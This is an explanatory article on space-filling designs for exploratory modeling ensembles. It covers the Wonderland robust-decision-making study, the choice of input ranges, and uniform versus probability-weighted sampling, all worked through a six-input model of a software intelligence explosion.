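# Space-filling experimental designs for exploratory modeling ensembles

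## What exploratory modeling is and why its runs are spread out

Exploratory modeling is a way of using computer simulations when nobody can say with confidence which assumptions to put into them. An analyst runs the same model hundreds or thousands of times under widely differing assumptions, then studies which assumptions lead to which outcomes, instead of reporting one forecast from a single best set. The practice took shape in the early 1990s at RAND, an American policy research institute, in work on combat models for the US Army. Analysts have since applied it to river management, water supply, epidemics and retirement policy. It suits models of AI growth because their inputs are also hard to determine.

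Here, a simulation model can be treated as a function, y = f(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ), that takes a list of numbers, the inputs, and returns another list, the outcomes. One evaluation of the function is a run. If each uncertain input has a lower and an upper bound, the possible combinations form a k-dimensional box called the input space. With two inputs, this box is a rectangle. The design is the list of points at which the analyst runs the model, and the ensemble is the set of runs, each with its inputs and outcomes. For example, a design of 1,000 points for six inputs is a table with 1,000 rows and six columns, and the ensemble is the same table with extra columns for the outcomes.

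### Deep uncertainty

Analysts use exploratory modeling under deep uncertainty. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) defines this as a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its inputs, or the value of its possible outcomes. Any one of the three is enough. For example, a government weighing the effects of a climate policy in 2100 does not know the odds of each outcome, as a casino does for every bet, and its advisers may not agree on which equations to use.

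Maier, Guillaume and colleagues (2016), in *An uncertain future, deep uncertainty, scenarios, robustness and adaptation*, place this among three ways of modeling the future. A modeler can consolidate the best available knowledge into one estimate, put probability distributions on what remains uncertain, or lay out several distinct futures without probabilities. They add that the same problem can often be modeled in all three ways, and that practitioners usually mix them. So whether uncertainty counts as deep depends partly on how much an analyst is prepared to assert. There is no reason to discard measured frequencies where they exist, and Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities that rest on solid information.

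### Two uses of a model

Exploratory modeling gets its name from a distinction Bankes (1993) drew in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*. In consolidative modeling, the modeler combines the known facts into a single model and treats it as a substitute for the real system. In exploratory modeling, the known facts are not enough to do this, so the modeler has to guess at some of the details. Each run is a computational experiment that shows how the world would behave if a particular set of guesses were right.

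*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) had argued a year earlier that confusing the two does damage. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions work well, even when they are very large and were written with primitive tools, because researchers can check their predictions against experiments. Nobody can run repeated experiments on a third world war to check a combat model. Bankes describes fictional but recognizable military planners who respond to this problem by adding detail. Their program grows to several million lines and hundreds of thousands of inputs, its operators manage only a few runs, and the detail makes it seem realistic even though no test has shown that it is.

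An ensemble can support a claim about all its runs together, even if no single run deserves belief. One such claim is "This policy does badly whenever costs pass a certain level, whatever the other inputs", which a single counterexample can overturn. Pruyt, Auping and colleagues point out in *Better Robustly Right than Accurately Wrong* that a policy debate can benefit from such partial knowledge, for example from knowing where a threshold divides the input space into parts with different behavior. Bankes held that a study produces an argument, and that model runs are at most some of the steps in it.

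That reply seems right, but only for the possibilities the ensemble covers. The argument can fail without warning if the true process lies outside the model's equations, or if the design includes no runs in the part of the input space where the claim is false.

### A classic study

The study by Lempert and colleagues shows both the method's appeal and the second of these dangers. They asked which near-term policies would allow strong economic growth and a healthy environment through the twenty-first century. Their model, a modified version of Wonderland (a small simulation of economy, population and environment), had 43 inputs and two regions, a rich North and a developing South. They organized the problem with a scheme called XLRM, named after its four kinds of ingredient.

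| Letter | Meaning | In the Wonderland study |
|---|---|---|
| X | External uncertainties, which decision makers do not control | Economic growth, the pollution the environment can absorb, birth and death rates, the values of future decision makers |
| L | Policy levers | Near-term measures that cut pollution per unit of output, with or without targets and cost limits |
| R | Relationships | The equations of the modified Wonderland model |
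| M | Measures of success | Four indices built from income and longevity, two of which add the environment; two cover the North alone and two the world |

A choice of X and R fixes one future. A future plus a choice of L gives one run, which M then scores.

The study first varied only the economic growth rate and the "decoupling" rate, at which pollution per unit of output falls. Eleven values of each gave 121 futures, with every other input held at a nominal value. In each future, the study compared 16 fixed policies, which raised the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region. Each policy's score was its regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy available in the same future. A mild policy looked safe when the measure counted only income and longevity in the North, but it failed badly in fast-growing futures when the measure also included the South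 and the environment. A wider computer search found that all 16 policies failed in many futures on at least one measure.

The next policies set targets. One of them, No Increase, required both regions to raise their decoupling rate to the rate of economic growth by 2010, and it did well across most of the 121 futures. But those futures covered only a two-dimensional slice of a much larger space. A search from 500 random starting points across the full range of inputs found a future with very fast growth, a resilient environment and high costs of cutting pollution in the South. In that future, No Increase severely damaged the Southern economy and scored −7 percent on the broadest measure, while the best alternative scored 6 percent.

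Safety Valve, the candidate that survived longest, keeps the target but relaxes it whenever the cost in a region passes 1 percent of economic output. It was tested on 5,000 points spread over the whole input space with a Latin hypercube sample, a design that uses every part of every input's range. Only the 2,278 futures with plausible populations in 2050 were kept, and Safety Valve had a regret above 2 percent in 51 of them.

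How much should 51 failures matter? The authors did not try to estimate the probability of those futures. They asked how likely the failures would have to be before some other policy became the better choice. Let φ be the odds of one failing future relative to one ordinary future. The expected regret of policy j is then

E_j = (2,227 × S_j + φ × 51 × F_j) / (2,227 + φ × 51)

where S_j is the policy's average regret in the 2,227 futures where Safety Valve does well, and F_j its average regret in the other 51. The best rival in those 51 futures enforces looser targets at any cost. It overtakes Safety Valve only when φ is nearly 10. At φ = 10 the failing futures together carry about 19 percent of the probability, compared with 2 percent if every future counts equally. When the authors allowed for a sudden technological advance, the required odds fell to about 5.

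The 2 percent is a share of points sampled from input ranges that the authors chose, some of them arbitrarily by their own account, so it is not a forecast. They note that a design with extra points in regions of high regret might have found more failures. They also don't recommend Safety Valve to any government, since Wonderland is too crude for that (it has no education policy, for instance, and no individual countries). The methodological result is firmer. No Increase looked robust on a map of two inputs, but a search over all the inputs found cases where it failed.

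### The order of work

The procedure in this study is called robust decision making, which means searching for policies that do acceptably well across many futures rather than the one that is optimal for a single forecast. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, divide it into four steps: structure the problem, generate cases, discover the conditions under which a policy does poorly, and weigh the trade-offs. Exploratory modeling doesn't have to involve a policy choice, since an analyst may only want to know when a model's behavior changes in kind.

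1. Set up the problem: choose the outcome of interest, the uncertain inputs and their ranges.
2. Sample the input space, which means writing down the design.
3. Run the model at every point and store the inputs with the outcomes.
4. Find the input regions in which the outcome of interest is concentrated, often with an algorithm such as PRIM, which trims the box down step by step.
5. Refine the picture with further runs where the first ones leave it blurred.
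6. Report the regions, along with the ranges and choices that produced them.

Analysts repeat this loop, and two teams may reach different conclusions. Kwakkel and colleagues found that robust decision making is open-ended and path-dependent because the analyst makes many choices on which the method gives no direct guidance. The experimental design is one of these choices. In *Towards an Analytical Framework for Experimental Design in Exploratory Modeling*, Moallemi, Elsawah and Ryan (2018) observe that the design affects both the amount of computing needed and the conclusions, and that researchers had written a great deal about analyzing ensembles but relatively little about designing them.

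### Why not a grid?

The most natural design is a full grid, which runs every combination of a few chosen levels of each input. The 121 futures came from such a grid, and it works well for two inputs. But m levels of k inputs require mᵏ runs. Six inputs, a plausible number for a small model of AI growth, need a million runs at ten levels each. That takes about twelve days at one second per run, which is tolerable, but a much slower model would make it impractical. With 33 inputs, even two levels each require 2³³ runs, or about 8.6 billion. At one second per run, these would take about 270 years and cover only the corners of the box.

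If a model's outcome always rises or always falls as each input increases, its extremes lie at the corners of the input space, where every input is at its lowest or highest value. Running such a model only at the corners is enough to find them. Bankes warned that this may not work for nonlinear models, because a smooth change in one input can make the outcome jump several times between the two ends of its range.

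Grids also waste runs on inputs that turn out to have no effect. If one of the six inputs has none, the million runs contain only 100,000 different cases, each repeated ten times. And even with a million runs, each input takes only ten distinct values, so if there is a threshold between the fourth and fifth values, the grid can't show where in that interval it lies.

### Why not one input at a time?

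An alternative that takes less computation is to vary one input at a time, holding the others at their baseline values. With six inputs at ten levels each, counting the baseline as one of the ten, this takes only 55 runs. Many modelers do something like this and call it a sensitivity analysis. Bankes considered the practice suspect for complex models when it consists of only a few variations.

Its weakness is that it can miss interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. For example, growth in a model might accelerate only when two inputs both exceed 1. Each input ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and has a baseline of 0.8. An analyst who raises either input alone to 1.5 sees no acceleration, because the other is still at 0.8, and concludes that acceleration does not occur, although it occurs in a quarter of the input space.

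One-at-a-time variation misses a larger share of the input space as the number of inputs grows. If every range is rescaled to the same length and the baseline is at the center of the box, the runs lie on lines that cross at the center, and all of those lines fit inside the largest ball the box can hold. In two dimensions, this ball is a circle that covers 79 percent of the square. In six dimensions it covers 8 percent of the box, and in 33 dimensions less than a trillionth. With many inputs, one-at-a-time runs therefore miss nearly all of the volume, which is out toward the corners, where several inputs are far from their baseline values together.

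In the Wonderland study, for example, No Increase did well when all the inputs were at their nominal values. It did badly when the cost of cutting pollution and the decoupling rate stayed nominal but the remaining inputs took the settings of its worst case. Similarly, Lempert and colleagues say that a small change to any single assumption in an environmental research group's scenarios would probably not alter the story much, but small changes to several at once well might.

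### Filling the space

A space-filling design covers the same input ranges as a grid without running every combination of values. The analyst decides how many runs the budget allows, then spreads that many points through the whole box, avoiding tight clusters and large gaps. All inputs change from one run to the next. Because the number of runs no longer multiplies with each new input, 5,000 points could serve for a model as large as Wonderland.

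Researchers can also use one such ensemble to answer several questions. Lempert and colleagues used the same kind of design to compare the spread of regret across policies and to rank the inputs by their influence on it. They could do both without deciding beforehand which inputs mattered or which combinations looked interesting. This is useful under deep uncertainty, where surprising combinations are often the ones worth finding.

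With a fixed number of runs, a space-filling design covers the input space more sparsely as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of 43 inputs divides the space into almost 9 trillion cells, so 5,000 points leave nearly all of them empty. A good design can still cover each input evenly on its own and, with more care, pairs and small groups of inputs. That is enough if a few inputs drive the outcome, but a spread-out design of ordinary size will probably miss an outcome that depends on a narrow combination of a dozen inputs.

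## Choosing the outcome, the uncertain inputs and their ranges

A space-filling design can only spread its runs within the input ranges the analyst sets. Moallemi and colleagues therefore place three decisions before any sampling: which outcome to record, which inputs to vary, and how far each input may range.

### The outcome of interest

The outcome comes first because an input is only worth varying if it can change the outcome. Moallemi and colleagues found no general technique for choosing outcomes, since the choice depends on the purpose of the study. Reducing a model's output to a usable size is easier to explain. Wiest, Nolzen and colleagues (2025), in *Low-regret Strategies for Energy Systems Planning in a Highly Uncertain Future*, ran a model of a net-zero Swiss energy system under 1,000 combinations of inputs to find the best uses of biomass. Models of this kind have about a million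 decision variables, but the team kept eight outcomes, the annual amounts of biomass going to biofuels, hydrogen, chemicals and five other uses.

Many models return a time series, such as economic output in each of fifty years. The analyst can keep the whole series or reduce it to one number: the value in a chosen year, the average over the period or, where records exist, the gap between the series and the observations. For a model of AI progress, the number might be the year AI first passes some level of capability. A single number leaves out the path, so a run with steady growth and a run with a late surge can look identical.

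Searches for input regions usually need a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether costs exceed a limit. Storing the underlying number as well lets the analyst change the limit without running the model again.

### Which inputs to vary

The candidate inputs are the external uncertainties (the X in XLRM) that could noticeably change the outcome. Most analysts use judgment to choose them, asking stakeholders, borrowing from social theory or relying on their own knowledge of the system. Moallemi and colleagues found few exploratory studies that had measured how much each input influences the outcome.

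In screening, the analyst measures how much each input influences the outcome, fixes the inputs that hardly matter at nominal values, and uses the runs to vary the rest. A common measure of influence is the first-order Sobol index, the share of the outcome's variance that would disappear, on average, if one learned an input's exact value while the others stayed uncertain. The total-order index also counts the input's interactions with other inputs. An input with a first-order index near zero can still strongly affect the outcome through interactions, so only a low total-order index justifies fixing it.

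In the Swiss study, Wiest and colleagues correlated each input with the regret of each biomass strategy, measured in cost. The correlations were all low, and they concluded that regret came from several inputs acting together. An analyst who had screened inputs on those correlations might have dropped nearly all of them.

Screening results depend on the chosen outcome and the input ranges. Moallemi and colleagues note that different outcomes can give different lists of critical inputs. An input with a very narrow range will look unimportant because it barely varies.

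### Setting the bounds

Some bounds come from physical or logical limits, such as 0 and 100 percent for a recycling rate. Where these limits are too loose to help, analysts use either the lowest and highest published estimates or one study's confidence interval. The interval is the weaker choice because it usually covers sampling error but not the possibility that the study measured the wrong thing. When experts disagree, the ranges should include every position a serious party holds. Each party can then see what follows from its own view without first settling the dispute.

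Bounds that are too narrow leave out futures that may occur. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, give the example of solar panels, which were largely absent from energy models' projections around 2000 and are now central to planning. Such omissions become more likely as the number of inputs grows. They calculate that with 15 independent, normally distributed inputs, there is about an even chance that at least one will be more than two standard deviations from its mean. If an analyst gives each of these inputs a 95 percent range, about half of all futures will therefore have at least one input outside its range.

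Bounds that are too wide waste runs and, as Moallemi and colleagues warn, lead to too many different conclusions. If six ranges are each twice as wide as they need to be, only one run in 64 falls within the needed range for all six inputs. Bounds that are too wide are still easier to correct than bounds that are too narrow, because an analyst can discard the excess runs instead of having to add new ones.

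Many analysts set an input's range by adding a margin on either side of a best estimate. Users of generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation reject this approach because a combination of inputs far from the best estimate may reproduce the observations just as well. They weight each combination by its fit to the evidence and keep every one with a weight above zero. This only helps when there is evidence to compare the runs with, which is seldom the case for a model of the far future.

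### Inputs that need special treatment

Suppose an input may lie between 0.01 and 100. If the design spreads points evenly on a linear axis, 99 percent of them land above 1 and about one in a thousand lands below 0.1. On a logarithmic axis, each tenfold interval gets a quarter of the points. The logarithmic axis makes sense when a doubling matters about equally anywhere in the range. It cannot include zero, so the analyst has to pick a smallest positive value, and that choice affects how many runs go to tiny values.

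**Dependent inputs.** Most designs vary inputs independently, although real quantities often move together. Wiest and colleagues list independent sampling as a limitation of their study and suggest copulas, functions that join separate distributions into one with a chosen correlation. Redefining the inputs is often simpler. For example, if a technology's cost cannot rise between 2030 and 2050, the analyst can avoid impossible pairs by sampling the 2030 cost and the fraction by which it falls. The analyst can also discard impossible runs afterward, as Lempert and colleagues did with implausible populations. The analyst should write the rule for discarding runs before looking at the outcome of interest, because otherwise they may also discard futures that are surprising but possible.

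**Categories and model structures.** Elder and colleagues distinguish parametric uncertainty, about input data, from structural uncertainty, about how to build the model. They observe that most energy studies that explore uncertainty cover only the parametric kind. A design can include both. To include three versions of an equation, the analyst adds an input, called a switch, that runs from 0 to 1 and assigns one version to each third of the range. The order of the versions is arbitrary, so a trend along the switch's axis has no meaning. Inputs that appear in only one version have no effect on runs that use the others.

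An uncertain time series, such as electricity demand over thirty years, has too many values to sample one by one. Moallemi and colleagues describe using a formula to build the series from a known starting level and a few uncertain numbers, such as the effects of economic growth and of price on demand. The ensemble then contains only paths that the formula can produce, so if the formula describes smooth growth, no run will contain a crash and recovery.

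### A small model of AI growth

These choices all arise in a model with only six inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks when AI progress would lead to a software intelligence explosion (SIE). This is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress from better software alone, with computing hardware and the number of human researchers held fixed. The level of AI technology, A, grows according to

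dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where R is research output, δ is a constant, λ allows for duplicated effort among researchers working in parallel, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Better technology raises research output in two ways. It raises efficiency, ν, the research work that one unit of compute does on a task AI can perform, in proportion to A^η. It also raises capability, α, the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. The share left to humans, 1 − α, shrinks in proportion to A^(−μ) and never reaches zero.

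An SIE needs both. Let L be the number of human researchers and X the AI labor that the fixed hardware can supply, measured in researcher-equivalents. Research output cannot exceed either L + X or L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where σ measures how easily one research task can substitute for another.

Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks. If σ is 0.61, even unlimited AI labor raises research output to at most about 370 times what humans achieve alone. If σ is 0, the limit is ten times, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. Human work therefore becomes the bottleneck if efficiency improves while capability lags. If capability improves but efficiency lags, L + X hardly grows, and roughly the same amount of AI labor has to cover more tasks.

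Progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of ideas, which means that λη/β and λμ/((1−σ)β) must both exceed 1. Nobody can measure η, μ or β separately, because technology has no natural unit, so Tadepalli uses growth rates, written g, instead. If research output and technology both grow steadily over some period, the equation for A implies that β × g_A = λ × g_R. Efficiency grows at the rate g_ν = η × g_A, so the efficiency returns, r_E = λη/β, equal g_ν/g_R.

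The capability returns, r_C, need one more step, because nobody has a list of all AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an AI completes half the time. If the share of research work in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), the human-only share shrinks at the rate k × g_h, where g_h is the growth rate of the horizon. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which an SIE with fixed hardware would lack, so only the software share s counts. The two conditions become

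r_E = g_ν / g_R > 1

r_C = (k × s × g_h) / ((1−σ) × g_R) > 1

| Input | Meaning | Baseline | Range | Where the bounds come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth of efficiency on fixed tasks | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Middle 95 percent of a distribution pooled from four estimates |
| g_R | Growth of research labor | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Top: an estimate that adds compute for experiments. Bottom: its mirror image on a log scale |
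| g_h | Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023, 107 to 161 days |
| s | Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Confidence interval from one study of algorithmic progress |
| k | How quickly long tasks thin out | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | The same fit with a lower cutoff, and a fit to software developers' tasks |
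| σ | Ease of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Bottom: no substitution at all. Top: the highest value in another model's range |

The three growth rates are in log points per year, so a rate g multiplies a quantity by e^g each year, and 0.92 means a factor of about 2.5. At the baseline, r_E = 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain progress. The same calculation for r_C gives 3.45, or 3.47 from the rounded values in the table. The baseline is therefore an SIE, but it would not be one if g_ν were about 7 percent lower.

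Whether an SIE occurs is a yes-or-no outcome. Storing r_E and r_C as well shows which condition failed and by how much. Across the box, r_E runs from 0.37 to 3.16 and r_C from 0.22 to 28.8, so each condition can hold or fail.

### How good are the six ranges?

The range of g_ν excludes one of the estimates behind it. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a science test, 1.17 a year. The other half is split equally among rates of 0.99 for language-model training, 0.92 for computer vision and 0.09 for gains that do not depend on the scale of training. The 0.09 is far below the range's lower bound of 0.42. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better methods made training 3.7 times as efficient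 over that period, or about 0.22 a year, which is also far below the bound. Better data made it 12 times as efficient.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumors of a higher figure, tenfold gains a year, which would put g_ν at 2.30. He adds that such figures are somewhat too high for this purpose, because some innovations help only as training runs grow, and training runs would hardly grow during an SIE. He expects the correction to be small.

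The missing values matter little for mapping where an SIE occurs. The efficiency condition changes from false to true where g_ν equals g_R, and g_R stays between 0.64 and 1.15. Every run with g_ν below 0.64 fails the condition and every run above 1.15 passes, so a wider range for g_ν would mostly add runs whose efficiency result is already known. A wider range would still change the share of runs that end in an SIE, as would switching from a linear to a logarithmic axis.

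The lower bound of g_R matters more, but no measurement supports it; it mirrors the upper bound. Tadepalli uses the growth in research and engineering staff at leading AI companies, but also reports slower growth across the sector, about 23 percent a year, or 0.21 log points. With g_R at 0.21, the efficiency condition would hold even at the lowest g_ν in the table.

The range for g_h depends more on the choice of period than on statistical uncertainty. The doubling time over 2019–2025 was 196 days, which gives a rate of 1.29, below the range in the table. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. That supports a narrow range for performance on METR's tasks. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues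 that horizons on real work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implies. An analyst who wants the box to cover both views needs a lower bound well under 1.57.

Ranges drawn from past data can also go out of date quickly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting a fixed sample of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The error also depends on training compute, so this does not mean that g_ν is seven times higher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80 percent of the speedup is due to AI.

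Raising g_ν alone in response would be a mistake, because headcount can stand in for research input only while AI does little of the research. If AI is causing the speedup, g_R has also risen, and the two inputs are no longer independent.

Some combinations of inputs in the box are hard to reconcile. Tadepalli varies the inputs independently because they come from unrelated data sources, but some of them describe related things. The highest value of s, 0.71, comes from assuming that algorithmic progress runs at 3.61 a year, while the lowest g_ν puts a closely related quantity at 0.42. The two measures differ enough that these values could both hold, but an analyst should be wary of any conclusion that depends on that corner of the box.

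No direct estimate of σ exists, but Tadepalli cites indirect evidence on how easily research labor can replace research compute. One estimate is 2.58 and another is −0.10, which amounts to no substitution. When σ is 1 or above, the capability condition holds automatically, but the formula for r_C divides by zero at 1 and gives negative values above it. A program that only extended the range of σ would therefore record failures where the condition holds. To include these values, the program needs a switch that turns off the capability condition when σ is 1 or above.

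### What screening would hide

In Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis, k, σ, s and g_h each have a first-order index of 0.02 or less, compared with 0.45 for g_ν and 0.11 for g_R. Fixing those four at their baselines would leave two inputs, which would fit on a single chart. But r_C would then equal 2.98/g_R, which stays between 2.6 and 4.7 over the whole range of g_R, so the capability condition would never fail. In Tadepalli's random draws, it fails 15 percent of the time.

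Varying one input at a time from the baseline would miss the same futures. Lowering k to 0.52 leaves r_C at 1.38, and lowering σ to 0 leaves it at 1.35. No other input can bring r_C below 1 on its own within its range. But r_C falls to 0.54 when k and σ are both at their lower bounds.

### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is compute for experiments. It includes compute only for running AI researchers, but real researchers also need compute to test their ideas. The estimate of −0.10 comes from counting only experiments at the largest scale. If that estimate is right, extra AI labor could achieve little without more hardware, and progress might stall even where both conditions hold. The upper bound of g_R includes experiment compute when estimating past returns, but experiment compute does not limit research in the model once the hardware stops growing.

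Tadepalli acknowledges this and other gaps. In the model, an AI that chose research directions better than any human would only be more efficient at that task, so the model does not include an explosion driven by superhuman research judgment. It also cannot represent full automation, since humans always keep some share of the tasks. The growth rates come from different periods. The rate for research labor largely covers the period since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

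Varying the six inputs cannot reveal the effect of a mechanism that the model leaves out. Elder and colleagues warn that the most influential uncertainties may lie outside a model's structure, where the analyst can only discuss them alongside the results. An analyst could add a limit on experiments to the model, using a third condition and a switch to turn it on, but someone would first have to work out the equation.

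## Equal coverage of ranges or draws weighted by probability

After setting the ranges, the analyst chooses how densely to place runs in each part of the box. Uniform coverage puts the same number of runs in every part of equal volume. Probability-weighted Monte Carlo draws inputs at random from distributions meant to express how likely each value is, so most runs land near the values the analyst considers likely.

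Uniform coverage shows where in the input space an outcome occurs, including in regions where nobody expects it. Weighted draws let an analyst estimate how often the outcome would occur if the distributions were right. Maier, Guillaume and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty, sensitivity and scenario analysis*, treat such methods as different ways of sampling the same space, and illustrate the choice with a reservoir. An operator needs a probability distribution for rainfall to estimate the probability that the water rises too high, but a rough distribution is enough to learn how strongly the water level responds to rainfall.

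Researchers who work on deep uncertainty usually start with uniform coverage. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, explains that analysts first treat all sampled futures as equally likely and judge their likelihood later with stakeholders, because nobody agrees on the distributions. Maier and colleagues (2016) add that modelers who put distributions on the future normally assume that the statistics of the process stay the same over time, which is doubtful when technology and policy are changing. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*, also note that experts tend to be overconfident, even about physical constants such as the speed of light.

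They also explain why people want probabilities anyway. A planner who has only a worst case has little guidance on how to choose that case or how much to spend preparing for it. With probabilities, the planner can weight the damage from an extreme case by the chance that it happens.

### The efficiency condition by hand

The SIE model illustrates how much this choice matters. Its efficiency condition, g_ν > g_R, depends on only two inputs, the growth rate of efficiency (0.42 to 2.02) and the growth rate of research labor (0.64 to 1.15). It is easy to calculate the share of the box formed by these ranges in which the condition holds.

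Suppose the design spreads both inputs evenly on linear axes. For any given g_R, the condition holds when g_ν lies between g_R and 2.02, which is a fraction (2.02 − g_R)/1.60 of its range. This fraction falls in a straight line as g_R rises, so its average is its value at the midpoint of g_R, 0.895:

(2.02 − 0.895) / 1.60 = 0.70

On logarithmic axes the same reasoning applies to the logarithms. The midpoint of g_R is now 0.858, and the share is

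(ln 2.02 − ln 0.858) / (ln 2.02 − ln 0.42) = 0.856 / 1.571 = 0.55

Doubling times are also a natural choice of input, since many researchers report them. A growth rate g corresponds to a doubling time of ln 2 / g, so efficiency doubles every 0.34 to 1.65 years and research labor every 0.60 to 1.08 years. The condition holds when efficiency has the shorter doubling time. If the design spreads both doubling times evenly, the condition holds in (0.843 − 0.343)/1.307, or 38 percent, of the space.

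| How the runs are spread | Share where efficiency returns exceed 1 |
|---|---|
| Evenly in growth rates | 70% |
| Evenly in the logarithms of growth rates | 55% |
| Evenly in doubling times | 38% |
| By Tadepalli's distributions | 56% |

Tadepalli uses a log-normal distribution for g_ν, with a median of 0.92 and a log standard deviation of 0.40, and spreads g_R evenly on a log scale. The result is close to 55 percent because both methods center g_ν near 0.92, slightly above the center of g_R, and treat the two sides symmetrically on a log scale.

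The model and the boundary are the same in all four rows, and the first three also use the same ranges. Only the number of runs on each side of the boundary changes. The share also depends on the bounds. If an analyst extends the range of g_ν down to 0.09, the lowest of the four estimates on which it is based, the share falls from 70 to 58 percent on linear axes and from 55 to 28 percent on logarithmic ones.

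The share of runs in a uniform ensemble that meet a condition therefore measures volume, on the axes and between the bounds the analyst chose, rather than probability. Anyone who reports that "70 percent of runs" meet the efficiency condition should also report the boundary, g_ν = g_R, because it stays the same when the axes change.

### What Tadepalli's weighted draws found

Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of the six inputs and computed both returns for every set.

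| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an SIE) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws, so efficiency is usually the bottleneck, whether or not either return exceeds 1. The joint share of 49 percent is slightly higher than the product of the two separate shares (56 and 85 percent), which is 48 percent, because both returns have g_R in the denominator and slow growth in research labor therefore raises both.

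The 49 percent is the share of draws from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli states that it "is not the probability of an SIE". Tadepalli adds that even someone who accepts the model cannot derive a precise probability from data that are this noisy and come from past rather than current AI development.

The input distributions support that warning. Only those for g_ν and the growth of the time horizon, g_h, peak near a best estimate. The other four are flat, on logarithmic axes for g_R and the task-length index k, and on linear axes for the software share s and the substitution parameter σ. So the 49 percent is partly a probability-weighted share and partly a share of volume, and it depends on the axes and bounds as the shares above do.

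Capability returns are 3.45 at the baseline, but their median across the draws is 2.01. This is mainly because the flat distributions for k and σ have medians of about 0.99 and 0.42, well below the baselines of 1.31 and 0.61. The bounds lowered the median return without any evidence that the lower values are more likely.

The log-normal distribution for g_ν has a different weakness. Tadepalli averages the four estimates to get its center and averages their margins of error to get its width, which ignores the disagreement between the estimates. As a result, the distribution gives a rate of 0.09 or less a chance of about three in a billion, although one of the four sources, with a sixth of the weight, reports that rate. This hardly changes the overall share, since drawing from the four sources separately, in proportion to their weights, would put the efficiency condition at about 57 percent.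 But an analyst interested in very slow efficiency growth would find almost no examples among the 200,000 draws.

### Which inputs account for the uncertainty

Tadepalli used the same distributions to measure how much each input contributes to the uncertainty about an SIE. Let Y be 1 if a draw is an SIE and 0 otherwise. If a share p of draws are SIEs, the variance of Y is p(1 − p), or about 0.25 here. For an input xᵢ, the first-order Sobol' index used in screening is

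Sᵢ = 1 − E(Var[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, once xᵢ is known.

To estimate the index, one can run the model twice with the same value of xᵢ and fresh draws of everything else, repeat this for many values of xᵢ, and correlate the two outcomes. If xᵢ alone determines the outcome, the two runs always agree. If xᵢ has no influence on its own, they agree only as often as they would by chance, and the correlation is zero.

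Efficiency growth has by far the highest index, 0.45, compared with 0.11 for research labor. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove 0.24 of the variance. The remaining 0.31 comes from interactions between efficiency growth and those five, so studying only efficiency growth or only the other five could not remove it. When Tadepalli sorted the draws by efficiency growth, none in the slowest fifth were SIEs, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli concludes that better measurement of efficiency growth is the most valuable next step.

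Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, point out that computing Sobol' indices requires specifying a distribution for the inputs, and that the indices are useful only if they are robust to errors in it. For the efficiency condition alone, with both growth rates spread evenly on linear axes, the index is 0.75 for efficiency growth (g_ν) and 0.04 for research labor growth (g_R). With Tadepalli's distributions, the values are 0.63 and 0.10. Research labor then appears more than twice as important, but efficiency growth still has a much larger index, so the advice to measure it does not rest on the log-normal distribution.

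### The hidden prior, and weights as a reply

Uniform coverage introduces an unstated prior (a distribution assumed before looking at evidence) into any result that depends on counting runs, such as a share, an average or a Sobol' index. Counting runs gives every part of the box equal weight, which amounts to assuming a uniform distribution on the chosen axes.

Defenders of uniform coverage can reply that the outcome at a given point doesn't depend on how likely the point is. An analyst can therefore run the model first and attach probabilities afterward, with a different set of weights for each view of the inputs. Each run at a point x gets the weight

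w = p(x) / q(x)

where q is the density with which the design placed runs near x and p is the density that the chosen view assigns there. The weighted share of runs with some outcome is the sum of their weights divided by the sum of all weights. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

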